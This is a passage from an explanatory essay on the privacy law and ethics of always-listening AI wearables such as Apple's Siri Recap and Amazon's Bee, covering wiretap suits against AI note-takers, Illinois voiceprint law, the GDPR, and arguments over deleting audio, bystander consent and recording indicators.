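Passing on a summary can be an offence too. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*, an overview of the federal law, notes that using or disclosing information from illegal eavesdropping is itself a federal crime. New Hampshire can also confiscate the device. Both New Hampshire and California bar unlawfully obtained conversations from evidence, so Nina's employer might be unable to use Ruth's notes in court there.

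### The argument that a summary is only a note

Apple's comparison with jotted notes has some legal support. These laws apply to devices, so nobody breaks them by listening to Nina, or to the next table, and writing down every word. In *Lopez v. United States* (1963), the Supreme Court admitted a tax agent's secret recording of a man who had offered him a bribe. The majority reasoned that the man had taken the risk that his offer would be accurately reported, whether from the agent's memory or by a machine. If federal law lets a party keep a perfect recording, a vague summary seems a smaller intrusion. *New Apple Watches have ears*, which criticizes Apple, grants that one can argue text is less invasive than saved audio.

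States are also limited in what they can forbid. In 2014 the Illinois Supreme Court struck down an earlier version of the state's eavesdropping law, partly because it criminalized recording conversations that nobody expected to be private.

The comparison works best for the wearer's own conversations in places where one party's consent is enough. It is weaker in California, whose Supreme Court distinguished in *Ribas v. Clark* (1985) between repeating a conversation afterwards and letting an unannounced second listener, whether a person or a machine, follow it live. A note Ruth writes from memory is clearly the first kind of act. Siri Recap looks more like the second, because it works from Nina's actual words rather than Ruth's memory.

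### Who would be liable

The wearer switches the feature on and so is the obvious person to prosecute or sue. AppleInsider's *Apple Watch owners face a legal gray area when using Audio Intelligence* (2026) says owners are responsible for complying with state wiretapping laws. *New Apple Watches have ears* calls it unfair that an owner might have to defend a transcription "made with Apple's encouragement", and suggests Apple should cover its customers' legal costs.

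Makers could also be liable, because the federal and New Hampshire laws apply to anyone who "procures" another person to intercept a conversation. A prosecutor would have to show that Apple meant its customers to capture conversations without the necessary consent, and Apple could point to its advice that wearers consider the people around them.

New Hampshire may be the first state to take a position. According to *State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch’s Always Listening AI Features* (Cox, 2026), the state's Justice Department said its Data Privacy Unit was "actively reviewing this matter" and had been in contact with Apple. The department said it was concerned about technology that may "capture or retain" people's audio without their knowledge or consent, wording that covers capture even if nothing is stored. The review is not a finding, and the department would not comment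 further.

The Illinois attorney general's office invited affected consumers to file complaints, and California's did not respond. Ilana Beller of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen said she had discussed the watch at a meeting of about 80 state lawmakers and staff. Rijo reports that lawyers in several states have asked whether the law still treats this kind of listening as eavesdropping.

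### The suits against AI note-takers

The closest court cases concern software that takes notes in online meetings. The case furthest along is against Otter.ai, whose bot joins a meeting and transcribes it. Justin Brewer sued the company on 15 August 2025 (*Brewer v. Otter.ai*, 2025), and the court later combined his case with others.

In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims against Otter.ai continue under the federal Wiretap Act, California's privacy law and Illinois's biometric law, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). She dismissed the computer-hacking claims. She found that several plaintiffs had not adequately pleaded a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). The plaintiffs may amend their complaint and have not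 yet had to prove their claims.

Otter argued that it was not an outside listener because it merely provides a service for the meeting's host, much as a tape recorder does. The judge thought it plausible that Otter was an outside listener, because the plaintiffs alleged that it kept the conversations and used them to develop its own products (Baird Holm, *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal*, 2026). A company that actually deletes everything and learns nothing from it would be much closer to the tape recorder.

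A promise not to look at the transcripts may not be enough to protect a company, though. In *Ambriz v. Google*, a 2025 ruling on AI in call centres, another judge in the same court asked whether the company was able to use the calls for its own purposes, not whether it had done so. By that test, a design that prevents the maker from reading transcripts is a better defence than a policy against reading them. For Amazon, the important question about Bee would be whether the company can open the transcripts.

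Granola's software is closer to a wearable than Otter's bot is. It captures sound directly from a participant's computer, so no bot appears in the meeting, and the company advertised that "Other people in the room won't know it's there." The plaintiff never used Granola or agreed to its terms. Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026), in *The Wave Continues to Build*, call this a novel kind of class action because another person's software recorded the plaintiff. Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* argues that Granola is in a worse position than Otter on notice and could lose even if Otter won. By the same reasoning, Bee's green light would help its defense in court, and Siri Recap has no equivalent.

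Granola will presumably rely on the consent of the customer who switched it on. The plaintiff argues that Granola broke California privacy law and other laws, and that the federal one-party exception doesn't protect interception for a criminal or tortious purpose. Bleicher and Landis (2026) explain in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that the crime or tort has to be independent of the interception. It seems a stretch to treat the unconsented listening itself as that independent wrong. If a court agreed with the plaintiff, though, the one-party rule would protect wearers much less in states like California.

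Other plaintiffs have had their claims dismissed early. In January 2026 a federal court in Illinois dismissed a claim over AI transcription of calls to dental clinics (Holland & Knight, 2026). The plaintiff had relied only on the federal Act. In July another court dismissed a case about Google's Gemini assistant reading private messages because the plaintiffs, who have since amended their complaint, couldn't identify any personal information that Gemini had actually accessed. A bystander would face the same difficulty, since someone who doesn't know a summary exists can't describe it to a judge.

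### Voiceprints in Illinois

Illinois has a separate law for biometric data, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which covers voiceprints, fingerprints and face scans. A private company or individual must give written notice and get a written release before collecting any of these, and must publish a schedule for destroying them. People can sue directly for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless.

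The duty begins when the company captures the voiceprint, so promptly deleting the voiceprint is no defence. A wearer who reads sentences aloud during set-up can sign a release on the same screen, but a bystander can't. An early suit against Otter, listed in Law360's *Pierson Walker et al v. Otter.ai, Inc* (2025), alleged that the company collected voiceprints without consent and had no published policy on when it destroyed them.

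It is unsettled whether the temporary traces that a wearable's diarization software computes are voiceprints. The traces distinguish Speaker A from Speaker B but needn't identify either of them. Meta made a related argument about its voice recordings, and Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that a judge refused to end the case because the parties still disputed whether Meta had obtained the recordings in a way capable of identifying the speaker. If courts decide that such traces count, any device that separates speakers in Illinois would need a release from everybody it picks up. Siri Recap would face the least legal risk because it doesn't label speakers or learn the wearer's voice.

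### Europe

Apple isn't offering Live Rewind or Siri Recap in the European Union at first. Other listening devices there come under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. The GDPR applies to "processing", which Article 4 defines as any operation on personal data, including collection and erasure, so there is little room to argue about what counts as a recording. Holding a friend's voice in a buffer for 15 seconds, transcribing it and deleting it are all processing.

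European courts have applied privacy law even to very brief processing. In 2019, while EU law still applied in Britain, the High Court considered police cameras in South Wales that scanned the faces of passers-by and discarded the data almost at once if a face wasn't on a watchlist. The court held that the cameras interfered with the right to private life even of people who matched nobody, but that the interference was lawful. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled it unlawful because the rules left police officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, but it left the finding of interference in place. Deleting data quickly helps a company meet its duties to collect little and keep it briefly, but doesn't free it from its other duties.

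The GDPR doesn't apply to what an individual does in a "purely personal or household activity". The leading case on this exemption is *Ryneš*, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in 2014 under an earlier law with the same exemption. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put up a camera after somebody repeatedly broke his windows. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the house opposite, and stored the pictures on a disk that recorded over itself when full, as a rolling buffer does over a shorter period. The court held that the exemption didn't cover a camera pointed partly at a public space, though it accepted that protecting his home and family could be a legitimate reason for filming.

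A wearable in a café captures people in a public space, as Ryneš's camera did, and a device that summarises client meetings isn't purely personal either. In either case, the wearer may need a legal basis for the processing and may have to tell people about it. Notes on a dinner at home with a friend look more like a diary, and the household exemption probably covers them. But the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing, as its preamble makes clear, so a maker whose servers handle a guest's words has duties to that guest even if the host has none.

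Article 9 forbids processing data that reveals health, religion, ethnic origin or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In case C-184/20, decided in 2022, Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his private interests, and the authorities would have published his partner's name online. The Court of Justice held that Article 9 covered the name because readers could infer sexual orientation from it. In 2024 the court treated orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though the customer might have been buying them for somebody else.

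On this reading, software that infers Nina's pregnancy from a drinks order and an appointment is handling health data, even though nobody mentioned her health. It is much less clear whether the drinks order alone is health data. If every possible clue counted, the software would need the guests' explicit consent to process almost any dinner conversation, and a court would probably try to avoid that result.

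The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, took effect in July 2026 and amended the AI Act, not these GDPR rules. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a separate part in November 2025. A leaked draft would have limited the stricter rule to data that directly reveals a sensitive fact, undoing much of C-184/20. The published proposal left that change out and kept the definition of processing and the household exemption as they were.

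Two of the proposed changes would matter for wearables. Information would not count as personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, which could help a maker whose servers receive only text without names. The proposal would also allow biometric identity checks when the person being checked has sole control of the data or the means of checking. This would cover a wearer's voiceprint kept on their own phone, but not a voiceprint the wearer's device makes of someone else in the conversation.

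## Arguments for and against relying on deletion

People who accept deleting the audio as a safeguard and those who don't mostly agree on how the wearables work. They disagree about what to compare the devices with and what a wearer owes the other people in the room. A friend might object to the notes a wearable makes even when those notes are lawful.

### Nobody can steal a recording that doesn't exist

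The argument for deletion is that a recording lets whoever holds it replay the exact words, recognise or imitate the voice, and prove what somebody said. Once the audio is deleted, nobody can steal or subpoena it. So a device that deletes its audio puts everyone it hears, including bystanders, in less danger than one that keeps it.

Apple makes this case for its own features and has persuaded some sceptics. The journalist Glenn Fleishman, who has followed Apple's privacy record for nearly 30 years, writes in Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026) that the measures seem well designed to prevent the worst abuses. Wiley Hodges, one of several commentators Tsai quotes, agrees that Apple has removed the fear of recordings and detailed transcripts, but asks, "So why do they creep me out?"

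One objection to relying on deletion is that a bystander may be comparing the device with a friend's ordinary watch, not with a device that keeps the audio. Even with perfect deletion, the device poses a risk that the watch does not, because it creates text that would not otherwise exist.

Deleting the audio also removes proof of what was said. This helps a friend who said something rash, because she can dispute the summary, but it hurts a friend whom the summary misquotes, because she can no longer use the recording to show that it's wrong. Deletion is probably better for bystanders in everyday conversation, where they seldom need to prove what they didn't say, but it might be worse for them in a dispute at work.

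### Notes, memory and software

The argument behind Apple's comparison with jotted notes is that anyone may write down what a friend told them without asking, and a summary holds no more than such notes would, so a wearer needs no more permission than a diarist does. A variant appeals to memory, since nobody asks a friend with excellent recall to forget things.

Apple is largely right that a Siri Recap summary holds little. After two weeks of testing, MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) concluded that the privacy safeguards limit the feature's usefulness. The objection that software notes are too complete therefore applies strongly to Bee, which keeps every word it transcribes, but only weakly to Siri Recap.

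The effort of writing also limits how many conversations people make notes on. Someone who has 12 conversations a day and spends two minutes on notes after each would write for 24 minutes every day. Almost nobody does that, so handwritten notes cover the few conversations that seemed to matter, while a wearable on an all-day schedule covers whatever it picks up. A person can also note only what they heard, unlike the wearable during Cox's afternoon in the café.

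Search also lets Ruth, from the invented example, find everything she saw of Nina over five weeks by typing Nina's name, when she would otherwise have forgotten most of it. And when Ruth repeats gossip, people know it came from her and can judge it accordingly, whereas a pasted summary looks like a neutral record.

Secrecy alone doesn't set the software apart from a diary, because nobody can see an entry that a friend writes at home. The risks of theft and legal demands don't set it apart either, since thieves can steal diaries and lawyers can demand them.

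The comparison therefore justifies only a short summary of a conversation the wearer took part in, kept for about as long as the wearer might have remembered it. Siri Recap's summaries are short enough, and they can be deleted soon enough if the wearer chooses automatic deletion. But when Cox tested it, its summaries were not limited to conversations the wearer took part in. Bee recognises the wearer's voice on at least one model, but it keeps far more text for far longer.

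### People who can't hear a conversation or hold on to it

Perhaps the most sympathetic argument comes from Hudson (2026), who otherwise worries about bystanders in the blog post *Apple is listening*. Some people miss words because of hearing loss, and others forget them soon afterwards because of ADHD or a memory condition. A device that shows or summarises what was said gives them something most listeners already have, so forbidding it would protect everyone else's privacy by burdening people who have few alternatives. Hudson adds that British employers may have a legal duty to consider such tools.

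Many people could benefit from a wearable memory assistant. Jawaid and colleagues cite estimates that 57 million people had dementia in 2019 and that 153 million will have it by 2050. They also cite earlier experiments in which SenseCam, a wearable camera, helped people with memory impairments recall events, and Memoro, an audio wearable, made people more confident in their recall without spoiling the conversation. The evidence for their own assistant is thinner. Ten people with self-reported memory difficulties tried it in staged conversations. Direct questions usually brought up the right memory, but noise and overlapping speech caused trouble. The team has not yet measured how accurate the answers are or whether people manage better with the assistant.

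Hearing loss creates a real need for these devices, but it doesn't justify listening to people without telling them. A person with hearing loss can explain the device to companions, and most would probably agree to it. Jawaid's team designed its assistant for speech captured with people's consent, and it shows on screen whenever it is capturing. Hearing loss is also a much stronger reason for a feature like Live Rewind, whose text soon disappears unless the wearer saves it, than for notes on the whole day.

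Deletion can make a listening wearable less useful to people with poor memories. Jawaid's assistant can show where a note came from only because it keeps the transcript. Someone with dementia may need a longer and more exact record than their friends want them to have, and promising to delete the audio does not resolve that conflict.

### Whether something worse would fill the gap

The blogger John Gruber, whom Tsai also quotes, argues that personal devices that record sound are coming whatever Apple does, and that the first popular ones will set an example for the rest. He therefore thinks Apple should lead with short summaries before other companies make all-day recordings normal. Gruber recalls stopping on a Philadelphia street with a friend and counting seven or eight cameras pointed at them, and he thinks audio recording will become similarly common. He also prefers a watch to a phone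 because someone could hide a phone in a conference room and collect summaries of a meeting they did not attend, whereas the watch listens only while it is unlocked on the wearer's wrist.

Others accept that Apple took care but draw the opposite conclusion. Reece (2026) quotes the analyst Ben Thompson, who credits Apple's precautions but wishes the company "wasn't early". Hudson thinks Apple did a good job but worries about the firms that will copy it with much less preparation. On this view, a reassuring promise gets people used to being listened to, which makes them more willing to accept careless products.

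A rough calculation shows what would have to be true for Gruber's argument to hold. Suppose a device that deletes its audio does 1 unit of harm to bystanders, and a device that keeps everything does *k* units. Let *f* be the share of Apple's buyers who would otherwise have bought a device that keeps everything. Apple's buyers would have done an average of *f* × *k* units of harm without Apple and do 1 unit with it, so Apple's entry helps bystanders only if *f* × *k* is greater than 1. If one buyer in 20 would have bought a device that keeps everything, that device would have to be more than 20 times as harmful. The calculation leaves out Apple's influence on later makers, which Gruber cares about most and which Hudson expects to work the other way.

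Hudson imagines an update turning more than 100 million watches into ambient recorders, but Apple limits the features to the Series 12 and Ultra 4. Because only people with those models can switch to listening, the change will be slower than Hudson imagines.

Gruber's forecast is not certain either. By Hudson's account, Google Glass, an early pair of smart glasses, became a joke within about 18 months because people could see the camera and disliked it. Nick Heer, in *Live Rewind Is a Creepy Part of Apple’s Audio Intelligence Suite*, expects people outside Silicon Valley to keep reacting badly to passive recording. Public dislike has stopped a product before, but people can't react to recording they don't notice, and a watch running Siri Recap looks like any other watch. The worry that the practice will spread is therefore stronger for Siri Recap than it was for Glass.

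### The harm that survives in text

The main argument against relying on deletion is that it removes the audio but leaves text that can reveal what people want to keep private. If a woman is hiding a pregnancy from colleagues, they would learn just as much from a line of text as from a recording. Hudson doubts that keeping a headline and a summary in place of a transcript changes much.

Much of the evidence in earlier sections supports the argument against relying on deletion, since ordinary words can identify a speaker and weeks of notes can reveal things nobody said. Deleting the audio is still worthwhile, because a voice reveals sex and accent far more readily than a short transcript does.

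A more fundamental reply is that learning something from what people say isn't always wrong. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, a philosophy paper, defends an Inference Principle, which holds that a person who waives her privacy over some information also waives it over whatever others infer from it. If Nina orders tonic water in front of Ruth, Ruth may draw any conclusion she likes. But the principle covers only legitimately obtained information, so even its defenders have to decide whether a watch that listens all day obtained its information legitimately.

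### Contextual integrity and the café

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a way to decide: information should follow the norms of the setting in which people shared it. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study of camera glasses, explains that these norms cover what people may properly reveal in a setting and how far that information may spread. The norms depend on the setting, the roles of the people in it, and the terms on which they share information, such as whether they tell it in confidence or mention it casually.

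In the café example, Cox's chat with the barista about a cheap video game was small talk, which a customer is free to repeat but will probably forget. A summary on Cox's phone changes only how long the chat is remembered. That breaches the barista's expectations mildly, if at all, and deleting the summary after a week would come close to meeting them.

The other customers were talking to the barista and accepted that people nearby might catch fragments. Cox wasn't listening, but he received a written account of what they said, so both the recipient and the terms changed. Deleting the audio doesn't prevent this, because the information reached Cox as text. Deletion does prevent another breach of the café's norms by keeping the customers' voices from reaching Apple or a thief.

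The theory has difficulty with changing norms. If most customers wore such watches, people would come to expect notes, and Cox's summary would then seem to follow the norm. Nissenbaum responds by asking whether the new practice serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. A café is a good place to talk partly because people soon forget what was said there, which counts against the watch. People who value a perfect record of their day may weigh this differently, and the theory has no formula for settling the disagreement.

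### A right to reasonable inferences

Contextual integrity is a way to judge how information moves. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, are more concerned with what organisations conclude from it. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, their 2019 paper, argues that European data protection law gives people some control over how organisations collect their data but very little over how organisations evaluate it.

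In "A Right to Reasonable Inferences", Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a new right against "high-risk inferences". These are conclusions that invade someone's privacy or damage their reputation, or that are hard to verify but used in important decisions. Before drawing such a conclusion, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the conclusion is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable. The person concerned could challenge the conclusion afterwards.

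Suppose a wearable in the café combined the customers' stories and noted that one of them drinks heavily. The maker would have trouble justifying this, because the customers weren't talking to the wearer and a stranger's drinking has nothing to do with helping the wearer remember the day. The story was also about some friends, so software that confuses speakers might well have picked the wrong person. But the price of the barista's video game probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

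The right would be hard to use against a wearable. It binds the organisation that controls the data, and Apple says it cannot read the summaries. The wearer may fall under the exemption for household activity, and the customer cannot challenge a note without knowing it exists. Wachter and Mittelstadt also accept that lawmakers would have to balance the right against trade secrets and freedom of expression. The right would help Nina most if her employer used Ruth's notes to decide on a promotion, because the employer would then have to justify the conclusion.

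### The bystander agreed to nothing

James Xander, another commentator in Tsai, objects that Apple's consent model is built around the device's owner. People can waive only their own privacy, so the wearer's decision to switch the feature on cannot justify capturing the people nearby. Hudson imagines six friends at a pub table, one of them wearing the watch. The other five have not consented, and few people would have the nerve to ask a friend to turn off a watch.

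The usual reply to the consent objection is that nobody needs consent to remember a conversation or take notes on it. The objection is weak where the device's record is comparable to notes, but it still applies to Bee's transcripts and to strangers at the next table, where the comparison fails. Bystanders do benefit from a deletion promise, but they cannot pick a stricter setting, and they get no notice if the maker changes its policy.

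Wearers and bystanders also view recording differently. Wang and colleagues surveyed 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses and 293 potential bystanders in China about six situations, from a street to a gym. On a seven-point scale, concern averaged 5.07 among bystanders and 4.59 among wearers. Wearers rated recording as reasonable even among strangers in a gym, at 4.17. The two groups differed most on limiting what wearers share and on asking for consent beforehand. Wearers who knew the glasses well were less concerned, but bystanders' concern was high regardless of how well they knew the glasses.

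These gaps are modest, and they come from a well-educated sample answering questions about cameras. People may mind a summary less than a video. But the direction of the gaps is consistent with the consent objection, since bystanders want a say that wearers are reluctant to give.

### Whether people talk differently near a recorder

Xander also argues that a device can change how people behave without anyone misusing it: "The possibility is enough." If any remark may end up in someone's notes, people will speak less freely, and deleting the audio doesn't help because they fear the notes. Hodges adds that people will suspect every Apple Watch wearer, including those who never turn the feature on.

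The best evidence comes from psychologists who use the Electronically Activated Recorder. For *New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)*, Manson and Robbins (2017) had students in Los Angeles wear the recorder for three days. To comply with California law, the students also wore a badge 5.5 centimetres wide with a picture of a microphone and the words "This conversation may be recorded."

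Seventy-two students completed the study and rated the recorder's effects from 1 to 5. They gave 1.4 for how much it changed their behaviour, 1.3 for how much it influenced the way they talked, and 1.8 for how much it influenced the people around them. These scores were slightly lower than those in a 2007 study of students who wore no badge. About 2 percent of the recorded conversations mentioned the study. Six students reported bad reactions to the badge, such as a friend's disapproval or a stranger's stares.

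This is fairly good evidence that people get used to wearing a recorder, but much weaker evidence about bystanders, because the researchers asked only the wearers. Manson and Robbins acknowledge that some people may have seen the badge and kept away without the wearer noticing. The study was also less intrusive than a commercial wearable. The recorder captured about 5 percent of the day, the recordings went to researchers the students didn't know, and the students could delete any clip before anybody listened (they deleted 1.1 percent). A bystander near a Bee has no such option, and a colleague may read the notes.

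Wang and colleagues asked bystanders what they would do near someone wearing camera glasses. Depending on the situation, 65 to 90 percent said they would take some defensive action. Between 52 and 80 percent would avoid the camera, and 26 to 51 percent would ask the wearer to stop. In a meeting, 35 percent would accept the camera, compared with 10 to 15 percent in other situations, perhaps because objecting to a colleague is risky.

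These are predictions about cameras, and people often do less than they predict. Taken with the recorder studies, they suggest that most people would carry on talking, while a minority would mind a great deal. Xander's argument is about people leaving out sensitive subjects, such as a diagnosis, which they could do while talking as much as ever. No study here measured that.

This argument is also in tension with the complaint about secrecy, since people can't hold back because of a device they don't know about. A clear warning lets them protect themselves but also makes them more guarded.

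### Lights, chimes and badges

A visible or audible signal gives bystanders the chance to object. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer quoted in *AI wearables want to remember everything*, a page from the US privacy group EPIC, shares the CNN reporter's doubt that strangers will notice a recording light or know what it means. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, only 41.3 percent of bystanders and 35.3 percent of wearers thought a light was enough. The table shows the extra signals each group wanted.

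| Extra signal | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
| A sound | 71.7% | 58.6% |
| A clearer visual indicator | 60.8% | 47.4% |
| A message to phones nearby | 41.3% | 24.6% |
| The wearer telling people | 34.5% | 59.7% |

Wearers prefer the method of notifying bystanders that leaves the wearer in control, while bystanders prefer methods that work even if the wearer says nothing. Live Rewind's chime is the kind bystanders prefer, but it sounds only after the words have been spoken. A chime when Siri Recap starts on a conversation would warn them in time, though it might sound dozens of times a day.

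In follow-up interviews with 20 designers and users, Wang and colleagues concluded that any signal strong enough to notice also disrupts conversation. The plain written warning on the Los Angeles badge hardly bothered the people who wore it, which suggests that this conclusion is too pessimistic. Fashion may be the bigger obstacle. One interviewee said a display on the front of the glasses would put them off buying a pair. Another asked, "What's the point of awareness? I know, but can I stop it?"

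### Capturing only people who have agreed

A stricter design would keep only the voices of people who had agreed to be recorded. In 2024 Limitless announced a version of this for its pendant, a consent mode meant to recognise an unfamiliar voice and keep nothing that person said until they had agreed aloud.

Recording only the people who agree addresses the consent objection more directly than an indicator light does, but the software still has to process every voice to leave some out. It would also keep voiceprints of the people who agree, and spoken consent does not meet Illinois's requirement for a written release.

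False matches also add up as a device stores more voices. Suppose it stores five and, for each, wrongly accepts one stranger in 100. A stranger then has about a 5 percent chance of passing as one of the five, so in a café with 20 strangers the device would accept one on average. The wearer's half of a conversation can also reveal the other half. If the wearer asks Nina, "Congratulations, when is it due?", the question reveals her pregnancy even without her reply.

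Asking bystanders for permission is harder in some places than others. The interviewees rated a system that sends permission requests to bystanders' phones 5.6 to 5.8 out of 7 for privacy, but the users among them gave it 2.6 for convenience. One pointed out that a wearer at a tourist site might have to ask 100 people. When two friends are at a table, the wearer can ask without any software. Agreement means less when a manager asks a new employee. According to *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of research, designs for consent still mainly serve the device's user, and negotiating with bystanders remains a separate problem.

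### Places where nothing listens

Devices could also switch themselves off in places such as clinics and changing rooms. Of the 12 protections the interviewees rated, this scored highest for privacy, with 6.8 from designers and 6.0 from users. Bystanders wouldn't have to do anything, and the protection wouldn't depend on the wearer's tact. Fleishman's gym already does something similar, using handwritten signs to forbid live streaming and ask members to keep other people out of their videos.

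Apple lets wearers keep Siri Recap off in places they choose, but a clinic cannot set this for its visitors. Location is also a poor guide to what people are talking about. Satellite positioning cannot distinguish one floor of a building from another, and Cox's partner had a therapy session at home, which no public list of sensitive places would have included.

### Keeping the text for a short time

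Deleting the text quickly probably does the most good for bystanders who never find out about the device, because it doesn't require them to do anything. It limits what a thief or a court could find and makes it much harder to combine weeks of remarks. It doesn't answer the consent objection, and a wearer can still read a note and pass it on within an hour.

Deletion has to reach everything made from the text. Jawaid and colleagues first kept their assistant's records in three separate databases and found that if a deletion failed in one, the memory could still turn up in a search. They therefore moved everything into a single database, and they treat a deletion that leaves any searchable trace as a failure.

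Makers could delete notes after seven days by default and let wearers keep individual notes for longer. People with poor memories would lose the most from a strict limit, but they could ask a friend whether they may keep a particular note. Asking this is easier than asking to listen all day, because it concerns one conversation and the friend can read the note before answering.
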